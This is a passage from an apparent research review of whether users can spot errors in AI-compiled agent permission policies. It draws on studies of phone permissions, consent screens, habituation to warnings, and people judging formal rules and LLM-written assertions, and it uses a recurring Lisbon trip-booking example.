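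In the survey, 57% of people claimed to have turned down an app because of its permissions, nearly three times the share who could back this up in an interview. People could also act on the permission list without understanding it. Of the five people who had turned down an app, two explained permissions very badly, and one of those two got none right.

Five interviewees both knew about the permission list and understood it well, but only two of them had ever cancelled an installation because of it. The other three may never have met an app that worried them, or they may have disliked a permission but wanted the app more. Early Android didn't let them accept an app but refuse one of its permissions, such as access to their contacts, so the phone recorded the same approval in both cases.

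Finer permission choices seem useful even to people who understand permissions imperfectly. Participants in Cao and colleagues' study said they would have preferred to give permission only temporarily in 24% of the cases where they granted it, and this was more common when they felt uncomfortable about the decision. Felt and colleagues had advised against letting users refuse permissions one at a time until people understood permissions better, arguing that it would complicate the screen without giving users more control. That position was reasonable in 2012.

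Android 10 allowed a partial test by adding an option to share location only while the app is in use. About 11% of Cao and colleagues' participants had this version, and two thirds of their approvals for location used the new option. Their refusal rate for location was 17%, compared with 15% on older phones, so the option mainly changed what people agreed to, not how often they refused. Many users of older phones who wanted the narrower permission must therefore have approved the wider one, which could not be seen from the approval rate.

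Users' stated reasons are consistent with this. In a quarter of approvals, participants said they thought the app wouldn't work otherwise. Bonné and colleagues found that people were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they granted, and they may have granted the other 10% reluctantly.

Location sharing is an encouraging model for compiled policies because users only had to choose a narrower rule that was already on the screen. Few people would think to write "only while the app is in use" themselves. On the Lisbon screen, the equivalent would be a button that changes the recipient rule from "anyone at Ana's company" to "only Ana".

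### Account consent screens

A consent screen is like the old installation list, but for an online account. Under OAuth, the usual standard, a service requests access to named parts of an account, such as the calendar or the contacts. The company that holds the account shows the request to the user. Once the user approves, the service can keep using that access without asking again. AI agents also use OAuth to reach email and calendars, so a user may approve both a consent screen for the agent's connection and a compiled policy for its task.

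Felt and colleagues compare Android's permission list with the dialog Facebook showed when an outside app requested a user's data. They describe a study in which King and colleagues ran a survey as a Facebook app and asked participants whether they had noticed the permission dialog when they entered the app. Only a minority said they had. This result may exaggerate how often people overlook these dialogs, because participants knew a privacy researcher had made the app, which probably made them less watchful than usual, and because some may have noticed the dialog and forgotten it.

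King and colleagues also asked general questions about the platform, such as whether Facebook itself makes the apps that run on it. Half of the participants got each question right. Unlike confusing one permission with another, this kind of mistake is about who receives the data. Users can make it with a compiled policy too. The rule that lets the Lisbon agent search for flights may involve a booking tool from a company the user has never heard of, and a table of actions and limits doesn't show that.

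People also need to know what will happen after they answer. Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *I'm trying not to get hacked*, observed seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities as they dealt with everyday security and privacy notices. When participants were unsure what a choice would do, they hesitated, avoided the notice, tried things out, or looked for help. The sample is very small, and the researchers make no claim about users in general, but their advice to make the outcome of each choice clear would also suit a policy screen. Someone deciding whether to remove the inbox rule, for example, would want to know whether the agent could still finish the booking.

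OAuth requests have traditionally been coarse. A typical one covers reading the calendar or making payments, but can't specify which month or how much. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), an extension to the standard, lets a service send structured details, such as the type of access, the actions and the data involved. For a payment, these can include the amount and the recipient. A consent screen could then ask the user to approve one payment of $390 to a named airline. That would deal with the payment error in the Lisbon policy, since a further $120 for a bag and a seat would need a new request.

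The extension standardises what the service sends, but the company that runs the consent screen decides how to present it. More exact requests give careful readers useful detail and make a narrower choice possible. They don't help people who click through without reading, and they can add text to a screen that already gets little attention. Whether users catch more errors on such a screen is an open question.

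### How far the comparison carries

Developers wrote phone permissions for everybody who might install an app, whereas a model writes a compiled policy for one person's goal. This partly helps the reviewer, who has just typed the goal and can compare the rules with it. Cao and colleagues' participants refused unexpected requests more than twice as often as expected ones, which suggests that the Lisbon user has a fair chance of stopping at the rule about reading the whole inbox. The user is probably less likely to stop at the payment rule, because it repeats their own figure and so looks expected.

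Phone users also had help from each other. In Felt and colleagues' survey, 71% of respondents had looked at reviews before their last installation, and six of the 25 interviewees had learned about an app's permissions from reviews or news articles. The researchers thought that a small, knowledgeable minority might protect everyone else by warning them. Nobody will have reviewed a policy that a model wrote a minute ago for one trip, so the Lisbon user can't rely on earlier users to have found its errors.

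Agents also use permissions differently from phone apps. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, point out that approval at installation assumes somebody knows beforehand which resources the software will need, while an agent often works this out as it goes. Runtime prompts suit phones because an app asks for only a handful of things, but an agent may need many pieces of data for a single request. Wu and colleagues conclude that software should learn to make most of these decisions for the user, although people in their own study, which used imagined scenarios, often allowed an assistant too much or too little. They think approval at installation could still suit an agent's OAuth connections. One of their examples also applies to the Lisbon policy: a careless or dishonest booking tool might ask for a passport number on a domestic flight,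 where it isn't needed. A missing passport rule therefore isn't always a mistake, and a reviewer has to know something about the trip to tell.

The phone studies measured who looked at the permissions, what people understood, what they refused and what they wished they had refused. None of them planted a faulty permission and counted who caught it. For permission lists shown at installation, the share of people who looked is a rough upper limit on the detection rate. The refusal rates can't be converted into a detection rate or a false rejection rate.

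Phone users could also postpone decisions and undo mistakes more easily. The most common reason Cao and colleagues' participants gave for refusing a permission was that they could grant it later. People rarely withdrew a permission they had already granted. Only 8% of all decisions took place in the phone's settings menu, and 40% of those withdrew a permission, which is about 3% of all decisions. Turning off an app's microphone access still stops it from listening in the future, but removing the recipient rule after the agent has forwarded private mail to Ana's colleagues doesn't bring the mail back.

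## Laboratory experiments on repeated warnings

Experiments on security warnings fill part of the gap left by the phone studies, because researchers can plant a harmful request, show people similar screens dozens of times and count how many notice it. Most of these experiments use a dialog with one important piece of information, such as the name of the company that made a program, so their results apply more directly to reviewing a single line of a policy than to reviewing a whole policy.

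### How researchers measure habituation

The usual explanation for habituation is that the brain forms a model of a familiar sight, automatically compares each new sight with it, and gives less attention to those that match. According to *Spotted* (2015), a news report on one of the experiments below, scientists have documented the effect in animals from sea slugs to humans. Researchers look for it in four ways, each of which misses something.

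| Measure | Sign of habituation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity | Visual areas respond less to each repeat | Whether the person then decides badly |
| Eye movements | The gaze rests on fewer points | Whether the person understood what they saw |
| Response time | Answers get faster | Whether a fast answer is careless or practised |
| Missed changes | People overlook new text in a familiar dialog | Whether they would overlook it if they had something to lose |

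Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used brain imaging to study repeated warnings in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*. Activity in participants' visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time they saw a warning and fell further with each repeat. The researchers also designed a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance. Participants habituated to it less than to ordinary warnings, both in the scanner and in a second experiment that tracked mouse movements.

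Response times are harder to interpret, because faster responses can also be more accurate. In *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits* (2020), Garaialde, Bowers and colleagues asked 19 people to choose which of two labels matched a picture. People averaged 1,158 milliseconds and 93.8% accuracy when the labels swapped sides at random, compared with 722 milliseconds and 97.6% accuracy when each label stayed on one side. When the positions became random again, speed and accuracy returned to about their starting levels.

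When the labels stayed in fixed positions, participants could answer from the picture without reading the labels. This made them faster and more accurate, but only because the labels never moved. Similarly, a user who approves policies without reading them is right every time until a faulty one arrives.

### Five days of scans and three weeks of installations

In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues tested whether a night's rest undoes habituation. They scanned 15 people at the same time of day on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day, participants saw 260 images for three seconds each, including 160 security warnings, which they rated for severity. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The other half rotated through four variations: an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom.

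Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the continued repetition, and by the fifth day the scans no longer showed a significant recovery. The changing warnings held attention better than the static ones all week, though the advantage in eye movements was modest. In the researchers' model, the number of resting points fell about a fifth more slowly for the changing warnings.

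Participants in the scanner had no decisions to make. Paying less attention to a warning does not necessarily lead to worse decisions, since someone may recognise a familiar warning at a glance and respond correctly. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested this in a field experiment, reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). For 15 weekdays, 102 students each chose, installed and ranked three apps a day from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, the store listed the app's permissions, and students could install the app or back out.

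The researchers told the students to refuse any app with one of four permissions: charging purchases to their credit card, deleting their photos, recording from the microphone at any time, or selling their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these permissions before starting. About half saw a permission list that always looked the same, and the others saw one that changed its appearance each time.

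| Permission list | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changed its appearance | 87% | 76% |

These percentages are detection rates in the sense used earlier, because the researchers had decided which apps students should refuse. If 5% of policies were faulty and users rejected 2% of the sound ones, a fall in detection from 87% to 55% would raise the faulty share of approved policies from 0.7% to 2.4%.

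The decline could have causes other than habituation. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the warnings didn't matter. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true of both groups, yet the group with the changing list kept refusing more often. That is a good reason to attribute the 21-point gap between the groups to attention, but it doesn't explain the 11 points that the group with the changing list also lost. Habituation, a lower estimate of the danger, or boredom with the task could have caused that drop.

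Why users stop checking matters for design. If they have correctly learned that errors are rare, as in Lijo's model of checking time, a new colour scheme gives them no reason to start again. Vance and colleagues argued in their 2017 paper that habituation is an automatic response of the brain, not wilful carelessness, so telling people to try harder won't be enough. The scans support the first claim better than the second, because they show that attention falls without any decision to ignore warnings, but not how much of it people could restore if they had a strong reason to.

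Time away from warnings also helped in the field test, where students had about twice the odds of refusing a risky app after at least a day without one, although the estimate is imprecise. Changing the list's appearance didn't increase this recovery.

The evidence on how long a changing design keeps working ends at three weeks. Performance declined even though the researchers had 16 variations and introduced new ones every four days. If the decline continued at the same pace, the changing list would reach 55% after about nine weeks, but no published study seems to have run long enough to check.

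### Making people look at the important line

Designers can also try to direct attention to the line that matters. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested several ways of doing this in three online experiments. In the first, 2,277 people thought they were being paid to review online games. The third game's website, which the researchers ran, displayed what looked like a Windows dialog for installing Microsoft's Silverlight plugin. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others.

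The second experiment, with 573 people, is closer to a permission policy because its dialog requested permission either to store a website cookie or to access all files and folders on the computer. Each participant in these two experiments saw only one dialog.

The third experiment added repetition by giving people five minutes to answer the same dialog as many times as they could. One line in the dialog counted how many they had dismissed, so they could ignore it. Later, that line changed to an instruction to press the other button.

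| Design | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from Microsoft | Allowed access to all files | Allowed a cookie | Noticed the new instruction at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 61% | 63% | 51% | 57% | 14% |
| Key line in yellow on black | 39% | 65% | 38% | 62% | 15% |
| Moving highlight and a five-second wait | 31% | 60% | 27% | 36% | 59% |
| User must retype the key line | 32% | 60% | 7% | 23% | 73% |

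People who saw the ordinary installation dialog were almost as likely to install the fake plugin as the real one. In terms of the earlier formula, their detection rate was 39% and their false rejection rate was 37%, so their approval was very weak evidence that the software was genuine. Refusing the real plugin wasn't necessarily a mistake, since some people may not have wanted it, but that was equally likely with every design.

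Retyping the publisher's name nearly halved the odds that approved software was fake. With the ordinary dialog, 51% of people installed the fake plugin and could not pick out its publisher from a list afterwards, compared with 8% of people who had to retype the name. Most of the people who still installed it after retyping had therefore read the strange name and gone ahead anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. They had paid attention but misjudged the risk, which highlighting would not fix.

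In the permissions experiment, the designs that made people wait or act lowered approval of the harmless request as well as the harmful one. Doubling the wait to ten seconds reduced approvals to 19% for the harmful request, for all files, and 24% for the harmless one, for a cookie. The longer wait made people refuse more often but didn't help them much to tell the two requests apart. Each new design had fewer than 40 people per version. Only retyping reliably beat the ordinary dialog, and only if people who knew what they were allowing are not counted as failures.

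The yellow and black design lost its effect most clearly. It did well when people saw it once, but after many repeats it was no better than the ordinary dialog. The designs that forced people to wait or act kept working, with 43% to 73% of people noticing the new instruction immediately. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, though these percentages imply somewhat more. The test was demanding because participants were answering as fast as they could and until then only one button had worked. Vance and colleagues describe a 2014 follow-up in which Bravo-Lillo's team varied how often the dialog appeared. Showing it more often reduced the share of people who noticed a change immediately to about a third of what it had been.

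These designs take extra time even when nothing is wrong, and retyping was the slowest. A faster option is to shuffle the answer buttons, which Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón tried in a 2007 laboratory experiment. People ignored the message less often in risky situations. Vance and colleagues list this result as likely evidence of reduced habituation, although the experiment did not measure habituation directly.

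### Habits learned on other screens

People also bring habits from one screen to another. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They used response times and visits to the help pages to distinguish careful answers from reflexive ones. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thought. Polite requests and buttons that made the decision sound voluntary lowered the rate of consent, although social psychology had led the researchers to expect the opposite. Their explanation is that years of licence agreements had trained people to accept such dialogs so they could get on with what they were doing.

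The size of the experiment makes the effect of presentation hard to dismiss. But none of the dialogs was faulty, so a lower rate of consent doesn't mean that people made better decisions. The result suggests that a compiled policy in a scrolling box above an "I agree" button would be at a disadvantage even if the user had never seen a policy before.

The evidence that ordinary notifications make people ignore security warnings is weaker. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023) describes two experiments, but both concern how one security warning affects people's response to another. In one, participants remembered earlier warnings and treated those on new websites the same way. In the other, people who recognised a warning from a site they trusted were less likely to read a similar one elsewhere.

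In one laboratory study, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those blamed their daily exposure to warnings, though people are not always good judges of why they ignored something. Vance, quoted on the security company Pindrop's blog, says that frequent notifications "likely contribute" to people ignoring rare warnings. That seems plausible, since Android users receive about 26 notifications a day, but his 2018 paper lists carry-over from notifications to warnings as a topic for future research.

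Vance also worked with Google Chrome engineers to show warnings at better moments, such as after a video ends or while a page loads, and people ignored them less. This supports having users review a policy before the agent starts, when they have just typed a goal and are waiting. A runtime prompt may interrupt them in the middle of something else.

### The claim that people always ignore warnings

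Even after three weeks of seeing the same permission list, students refused more than half of the risky apps, which suggests that some people keep reading warnings. Laboratory experiments also tend to make people look more careless than they are. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe a banking experiment with increasingly alarming signs of danger. Two thirds of the people playing a role ignored every sign, compared with a third of those using their own passwords.

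Browser records are useful because they capture how people respond to warnings on real websites. A large 2013 field study by Akhawe and Felt, cited in Vance and colleagues' 2017 paper, found that responses depended on the warning. People complied least often with warnings about the most common secure-connection error, and responded to them fastest. This fits habituation, but people may also have learned from experience that common errors are harmless.

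Chrome's later redesign of that warning aimed to improve people's understanding of it and increase the share who turned back. As Korka and colleagues describe it, the new design made the safe choice more attractive and hid the unsafe one behind an "advanced" button, which can steer even people who don't understand the warning. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a similar effect in a field experiment on cookie banners. People accepted all cookies more than half of the time when the banner didn't push them either way, but putting an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted their choices towards whatever was easier to reach.

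A policy screen could use the same method by making "only Ana" the main button and putting "anyone at Ana's company" behind another click. More users would end up with the narrower rule, including those who read nothing. This works for the recipient rule because the narrow version is clearly safe and sufficient. It works less well for passport details, where the narrower choice may stop the booking. A browser can nearly always recommend leaving a suspicious site, but a policy screen has to ask the user because the right choice often isn't clear in advance.

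### Policies that look alike

Users who answer a prompt for every action see far more requests than those who approve one policy per task, and their detection also falls over long coding sessions. Students in the field test each saw about 70 permission lists over the three weeks. Someone who gives an agent five tasks a day would see about as many policies in that time, while someone who gives it one a day would take 14 weeks and have at least a night's rest between policies. Occasional users may therefore habituate much less.

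The field test suggests that people can miss details in policies even when the subject varies, with one about Lisbon and the next about a phone bill. In the list that always looked the same, the permissions changed with every app, but detection still fell to 55%. The layout stayed constant, as it would in a table of actions, decisions and limits.

In other ways the students had an easier job than a policy reviewer. About 37% of the lists they saw contained a risky permission, so they had frequent practice at refusing, while most compiled policies will probably be sound. Students also knew the four bad permissions by heart. The Lisbon user has no such list, and has to work out that a limit on each payment doesn't limit total spending on the trip. The user's detection rate would probably start below 87%. On the other hand, the user's own money and mail are at stake, which may make them more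 careful than a student earning course credit.

The third experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues most closely resembles reviewing a faulty policy after many sound ones. A line that users have learned to skip now matters, such as a recipient rule that always named one person and now covers a company. Making the user retype the recipient would probably catch many such errors. But the dialog in the experiment had only one important line, while the Lisbon policy has five, any of which could be wrong. Retyping all five would be tedious enough that people would start copying without thinking or give up on policies.

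Changing the whole screen each time can also make people slower and less accurate, as happened to Garaialde and colleagues' participants when the layout stopped being predictable. Korka and colleagues cite research in which a standard table helped people compare privacy policies. A reviewer who knows where the payment limit always appears can find it quickly. Vance and colleagues (2017) suggest using changing designs to draw attention to new information on familiar-looking warnings, which might hold people's attention without making the layout unpredictable. For a compiled policy, software could keep the table fixed and animate only the rules that are broader than those the user has approved before.

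Marking changes from earlier policies would help with the recipient rule if the user had previously sent mail only to named people. It would not help on the first trip, when there is no earlier policy to compare with, and it would miss an error that had been there from the start. If every earlier policy had also let the agent read the whole inbox, the inbox rule would be unmarked.

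## Experiments on finding errors in formal rules

A policy reviewer has to work out what each rule allows, whereas the students in the field test had a list of permissions to refuse. Several researchers have tested this skill with formal rules, which are written in a notation so precise that a computer can apply them and every judgement about them is either right or wrong. Participants had time to study each rule, so inattention is a less likely explanation for their mistakes.

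### Rules for a game of capture the flag

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check rules for simulated robots playing capture the flag. The blue team wins by bringing the flag home without running into the red agents, which never move. The researchers wrote the rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for what has to be true and when, such as "always stay out of this area" or "reach the flag at some point before step 20".

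For each set of rules, participants chose one of three answers: every plan that follows the rules wins, no plan can follow the rules, or some plan that follows the rules loses. Each person judged 30 of 60 possible cases and earned 67 cents per correct answer plus a $5 fee, with a further $25 for the best scores.

Participants got an average of 13.6 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. That is better than the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three answers, but worse than the 50% expected from always answering "every plan wins", since half of the 60 cases were sound.

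People usually judged sound rules correctly but misjudged rules that allowed a losing plan, by a large margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. For a permission policy, it is worse than the opposite bias, because people mostly missed the rules that allowed harm.

They also compared three renderings of the rules: the raw formula, a decision tree, and an English translation with one condition per line and nested conditions indented. Accuracy did not vary significantly with the rendering, the length of the rules, or the depth of their nesting. Participants tended to prefer the English version, and several said it helped to see the meaning of each symbol in words.

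This result is discouraging for designers who hope that plain English will make a policy reviewable. People liked the English version, which was a faithful translation of the rules, like the second Lisbon rendering, but it did not clearly help them find errors. With about 600 judgements per rendering, the experiment probably would have detected a large advantage, but it could have missed a small one.

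Thirteen participants rated themselves familiar with formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. More familiar participants tended to score somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and the 13 were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

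Training may not fix this quickly. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory, tested active learning, in which people work with the material instead of only reading about it. Accuracy averaged 65%, compared with the earlier 45%. The teaching method doesn't explain the difference, because people who had active learning, with or without feedback, did not differ significantly from those who had none.

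Siu and colleagues also checked whether other researchers had evidence that formal rules are easy to interpret. Of 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, none had tested it on readers other than the papers' own authors.

### Assertions written by a language model

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the review of a compiled policy, because a language model had written the rules and participants had a plain-English description of the goal. The participants were 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each saw ten short functions, each with a description of what the function should do and an assertion, which is a line of code that raises an error unless a stated condition holds. The programmers said whether each assertion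 was right and how confident they were. Half of the assertions were wrong, meaning that they would raise an error on some correct result.

| | Correct assertions | Incorrect assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Share that programmers judged accurately | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Average time when they judged accurately | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average time when they judged wrongly | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |

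The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. They did about as well as chance on the incorrect assertions, but they were not simply guessing, since they accepted correct assertions more often. In the earlier formula, their detection rate is 49% and their false rejection rate is 26%. If 5% of assertions were faulty to begin with, about 3.5% of the ones they approved would be faulty.

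Participants' confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both kinds of assertion, whether or not their judgement was accurate. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that years of programming, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy.

The paper opens with a wrong assertion that looks reasonable. A function has to report whether any two numbers in a list are closer than some threshold. Under the model's assertion, if the function answers "yes", the list must contain two numbers that close. The assertion covers only pairs where `i != j`, to avoid comparing a number with itself. But `i` and `j` are the numbers themselves, not their positions in the list.

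Suppose the list is 2, 2, 5 and the threshold is 1. The two 2s are zero apart, so "yes" is correct. The assertion skips that pair because the values are equal, compares only 2 and 5, which are three apart, and raises an error. A programmer who trusted it would look for a bug in a function that works. The assertion also checks nothing when the function answers "no", so a function that always answered "no" would pass.

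In the experiment, 77% of the programmers who saw a correct assertion for this function recognised it as correct, while only 18% of those who saw an incorrect one recognised it as incorrect. For a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without duplicates, the figures were 92% and 10%. The incorrect assertion for that function had a condition about duplicates, but it counted them in the function's result, which has none, instead of in the input list.

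Both errors attach a sensible-looking condition to the wrong thing. The payment rule in the Lisbon policy does the same, because its "under $400" limit applies to each payment rather than to the whole trip.

### Comments that explain the rule

Kaufman and colleagues also tested whether plain-language comments help. Each assertion appeared without a comment or with one of four kinds: an exact description, one that left out a condition, one that added a condition the code didn't have, or one that did both. They had predicted in a preregistered plan that comments would improve judgement. Comments gave no significant benefit overall. Even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy, and people who had them took about 20 seconds longer than people who had no comment.

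The odds of an accurate judgement were 42% lower when comments left out a condition than when they were exact. Accuracy was 54% with the incomplete comments and 63% with no comments, a difference the researchers treat as anecdotal. Confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. This rise is the firmer result, because the loss of accuracy only just reached statistical significance and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

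For a permission policy, a description that adds a condition the rule lacks, like Conseca's explanation of its recipient rule, seems more dangerous than one that leaves a condition out. Kaufman and colleagues report no clear drop in accuracy from comments that add conditions. But each kind of comment received only about 140 judgements, and half of the assertions beneath them were correct, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop.

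GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and newer models make fewer mistakes. This lowers p, the share of faulty rules, but has much less effect on how well people find the remaining faults. Those faults may even be harder to find, since the obvious errors are likely to disappear first.

Newer models still make this type of error. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) includes a pattern that GPT-5 wrote in September 2025 to check dates in the order day, month, year. The pattern puts the month first, so it rejects 31-12-2025. GPT-5 also warned, correctly, that the pattern checked only the structure of a date and not whether the day existed, but this warning draws attention to a different problem.

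### Why careful readers miss errors

To find out how people reach these judgements, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each, all with exact comments. In 31 of the 50 cases, the programmer read the English first, so they already knew what the code was supposed to mean when they checked whether it agreed.

The most useful technique was comparing clauses, which means checking whether each requirement in the description appears in the assertion. It works well when a requirement is missing. One function had to check that its three inputs were all whole numbers, and a participant saw at once that the assertion left this out. Programmers in the main experiment also did well on that function, recognising 75% of the incorrect assertions and 82% of the correct ones. Comparing clauses works badly when a clause is present but its meaning is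 slightly wrong, as with `i != j` or the condition about duplicates.

A reader can catch those errors by inventing an example that breaks the rule, such as a list with two equal numbers. Programmers did this 18 of the 29 times they judged an assertion wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected an error and used the example to confirm it. They seldom tested a rule this way if it looked right, which fits the main experiment, where people accepted incorrect assertions faster than they rejected them.

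Intuition was the least reliable method. Programmers relied on it at least partly in 12 cases and got seven of them wrong, which made up most of the 11 wrong answers in total. The study was small, and the researchers chose the five functions because programmers in the main experiment had found them either unusually lopsided or unusually even. The way people worked is therefore more informative than the exact counts.

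Siu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results. The question was whether every permitted plan wins, but people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A user does the same thing if they imagine the Lisbon agent buying a $390 ticket and writing to Ana, and the policy seems fine because it allows this. The policy also allows ten payments of $390 and a message to Ana's manager.

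Another possible explanation, which Kaufman and colleagues also consider, is that people trust AI output too readily. This probably doesn't fully explain the bias, because a similar one appears where no AI is involved. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment by Greenman and colleagues, in which students and researchers judged whether a sequence of events satisfied a rule in temporal logic. They did better overall, perhaps because they had training and only two answers to choose from, but they again had the most trouble with cases that broke the rule. Computer scientists trained in an older specification language, Z, showed the bias too. They also tended to treat a rule as relevant whenever its wording matched the case.

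The bias towards accepting rules is not universal. For one function tested by Kaufman and colleagues, only 18% of programmers recognised the correct assertion as correct, while 82% recognised the incorrect one as incorrect. Reviewers may also reject a sound rule because it looks wrong.

### Descriptions that don't match the rules

In the experiments described so far, participants could see the rules themselves. Most users will see only a description, and if a model writes it, the description can contain errors that the rules do not.

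*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* tested this without human judges, using 587 access policies for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. A model explained each policy in English, and a model then had to rebuild the policy from the explanation alone. Software checked mathematically whether the original and rebuilt policies allowed exactly the same requests. If they did, the explanation had preserved everything that determines which requests the policy allows.

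Most of the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, rebuilt an equivalent policy in 86% to 94% of cases, but one did so in only 36%. The other models did so in 15% to 46% of cases.

The researchers also had software compare the wording of the first explanation with that of a new explanation of the rebuilt policy. For the reasoning models, the similarity scores were 91% to 96%, even for the model whose rebuilt policy usually differed from the original. Two explanations can therefore read almost alike while the policies they describe allow different things. The reasoning models were also given a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed, and they labelled only 59% to 68% of the requests correctly.

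When a round trip fails, the error could be in either half, since a model can misread a good explanation. Even when it succeeds, a person might not understand the explanation, which might repeat the policy's technical terms. The 587 policies are variations on 41 originals, so they are less diverse than 587 unrelated policies would be.

Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs*, tested descriptions of access rules written for managers with no technical background. Their system works out an organisation's access rules from records of who used what, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then rewrites them as a business document without jargon. A different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored how well the document captured each rule. Average scores ranged from 90.0% to 99.8% over five sets of rules. No person read the documents, so the study did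 not test whether managers could understand them.

The lowest score, an average of 90%, came from the smallest set, which had three rules. The text had merged two overlapping rules into one. Two of the three rules scored 100%, so the third must have scored about 70%. The text therefore misdescribed one rule in three despite the 90% average.

The two email rules in the Lisbon policy are easy to merge by mistake. A writer who wants a smooth summary might put "The agent can read and send email to arrange the trip with Ana's company." Each phrase has some basis in the rules, but most readers would conclude that the agent can read only messages about the trip, when it can read the whole inbox.

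Using models for scoring also has weaknesses. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), models checked for errors in specifications that software would turn into interactive tools. They agreed modestly with human answers (a kappa of 0.218, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) and flagged errors in 64% of cases, compared with 44% for people. The paper recommends using models to screen for likely errors and leaving the decision to people.

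Using a different model as the judge, as Kumar and colleagues did, helps only if the two models make different mistakes. According to *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), different models tend to make the same mistakes when they turn ordinary language into formal specifications.

Careful human review can find errors that automatic checks miss. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a reviewer checked 300 programming problems with formal specifications, without help from any model. The review confirmed errors in 21 of them, and an attempt to prove the programs correct confirmed one more. In 14 problems the specification itself was wrong, and review and proof both found the error in only three of these. Each method missed much of what the other caught, so there is good reason to use both. But unlike a user approving a travel policy, this reviewer could read the formal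 notation and was checking a fixed set of problems as a job.

### From programmers to users

Unlike the programmers, who had to accept someone else's description of each function, users know their own goal. The findings on expected and unexpected phone requests suggest that this knowledge will help more with the inbox rule than with the payment rule.

The think-aloud study suggests the same. If programmers tend to read the description first and then look for code that agrees with it, someone who has just written the request will probably do so even more, and may read their own meaning of "under $400" into the rule. No published experiment seems to have compared people reviewing rules for their own goals with people reviewing rules for someone else's, so the size and direction of the effect are uncertain.

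Permission rules are also simpler than the logic in these experiments. The Lisbon policy, for example, has no nested conditions or time limits. But real access policies can be more complicated, and technical people struggle with those too. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, 41 students and software engineers read a raw policy file in which several restrictive statements surrounded one that opened every storage folder. Only 25 listed everything the policy exposed, although 29 named at least one folder it shouldn't have exposed.

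The same participants compared two policies that looked different but allowed exactly the same things, and listed what had been added and removed. Only 18 saw that nothing had been added, and only 16 that nothing had been removed. Most people reported changes that didn't exist, the opposite of the affirmation bias. The question probably contributed, since asking what changed suggests that something did. Asking policy reviewers "What here goes further than you wanted?" might catch more errors than asking "Is this correct?", but it would probably also produce more false alarms.

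Programmers also judged one assertion at a time, whereas a policy has several rules. The Lisbon policy has three rules that allow too much. If a reader had a 49% chance of catching each one, independently, they would find at least one 87% of the time but all three only 12% of the time. Someone who corrects the recipient error may well consider the review complete and approve the other two faulty rules. If the same reader wrongly rejected 26% of sound rules, they would object to at least one rule in 78% of policies with five sound rules. Real users would probably object much less often, because they expect most rules to be fine, but they would then also miss more of the bad ones.

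The programmers took more than a minute and a half per assertion on average. At that pace, five rules would take about nine minutes, which is longer than many people would spend booking the flight themselves. Half of the rules in both main experiments were faulty, so the low-prevalence effect would probably make detection worse in real policies, where faults are rarer. For rules as subtle as the payment rule, 49% is more likely to overestimate than underestimate what ordinary users would catch by reading.

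## Experiments on how a policy is presented

The programmers who judged model-written assertions rarely came up with an example that broke a rule unless they already suspected an error. Software can do some of this checking for reviewers by combining the rules to show their overall effect, running concrete cases through them, or showing where one version of a policy allows more than another. Researchers have tested these kinds of display, mostly on file permissions, program code and home automation. No published experiment seems to have tested any of them on people reviewing a policy that a model wrote from a goal they gave it.

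### Grids

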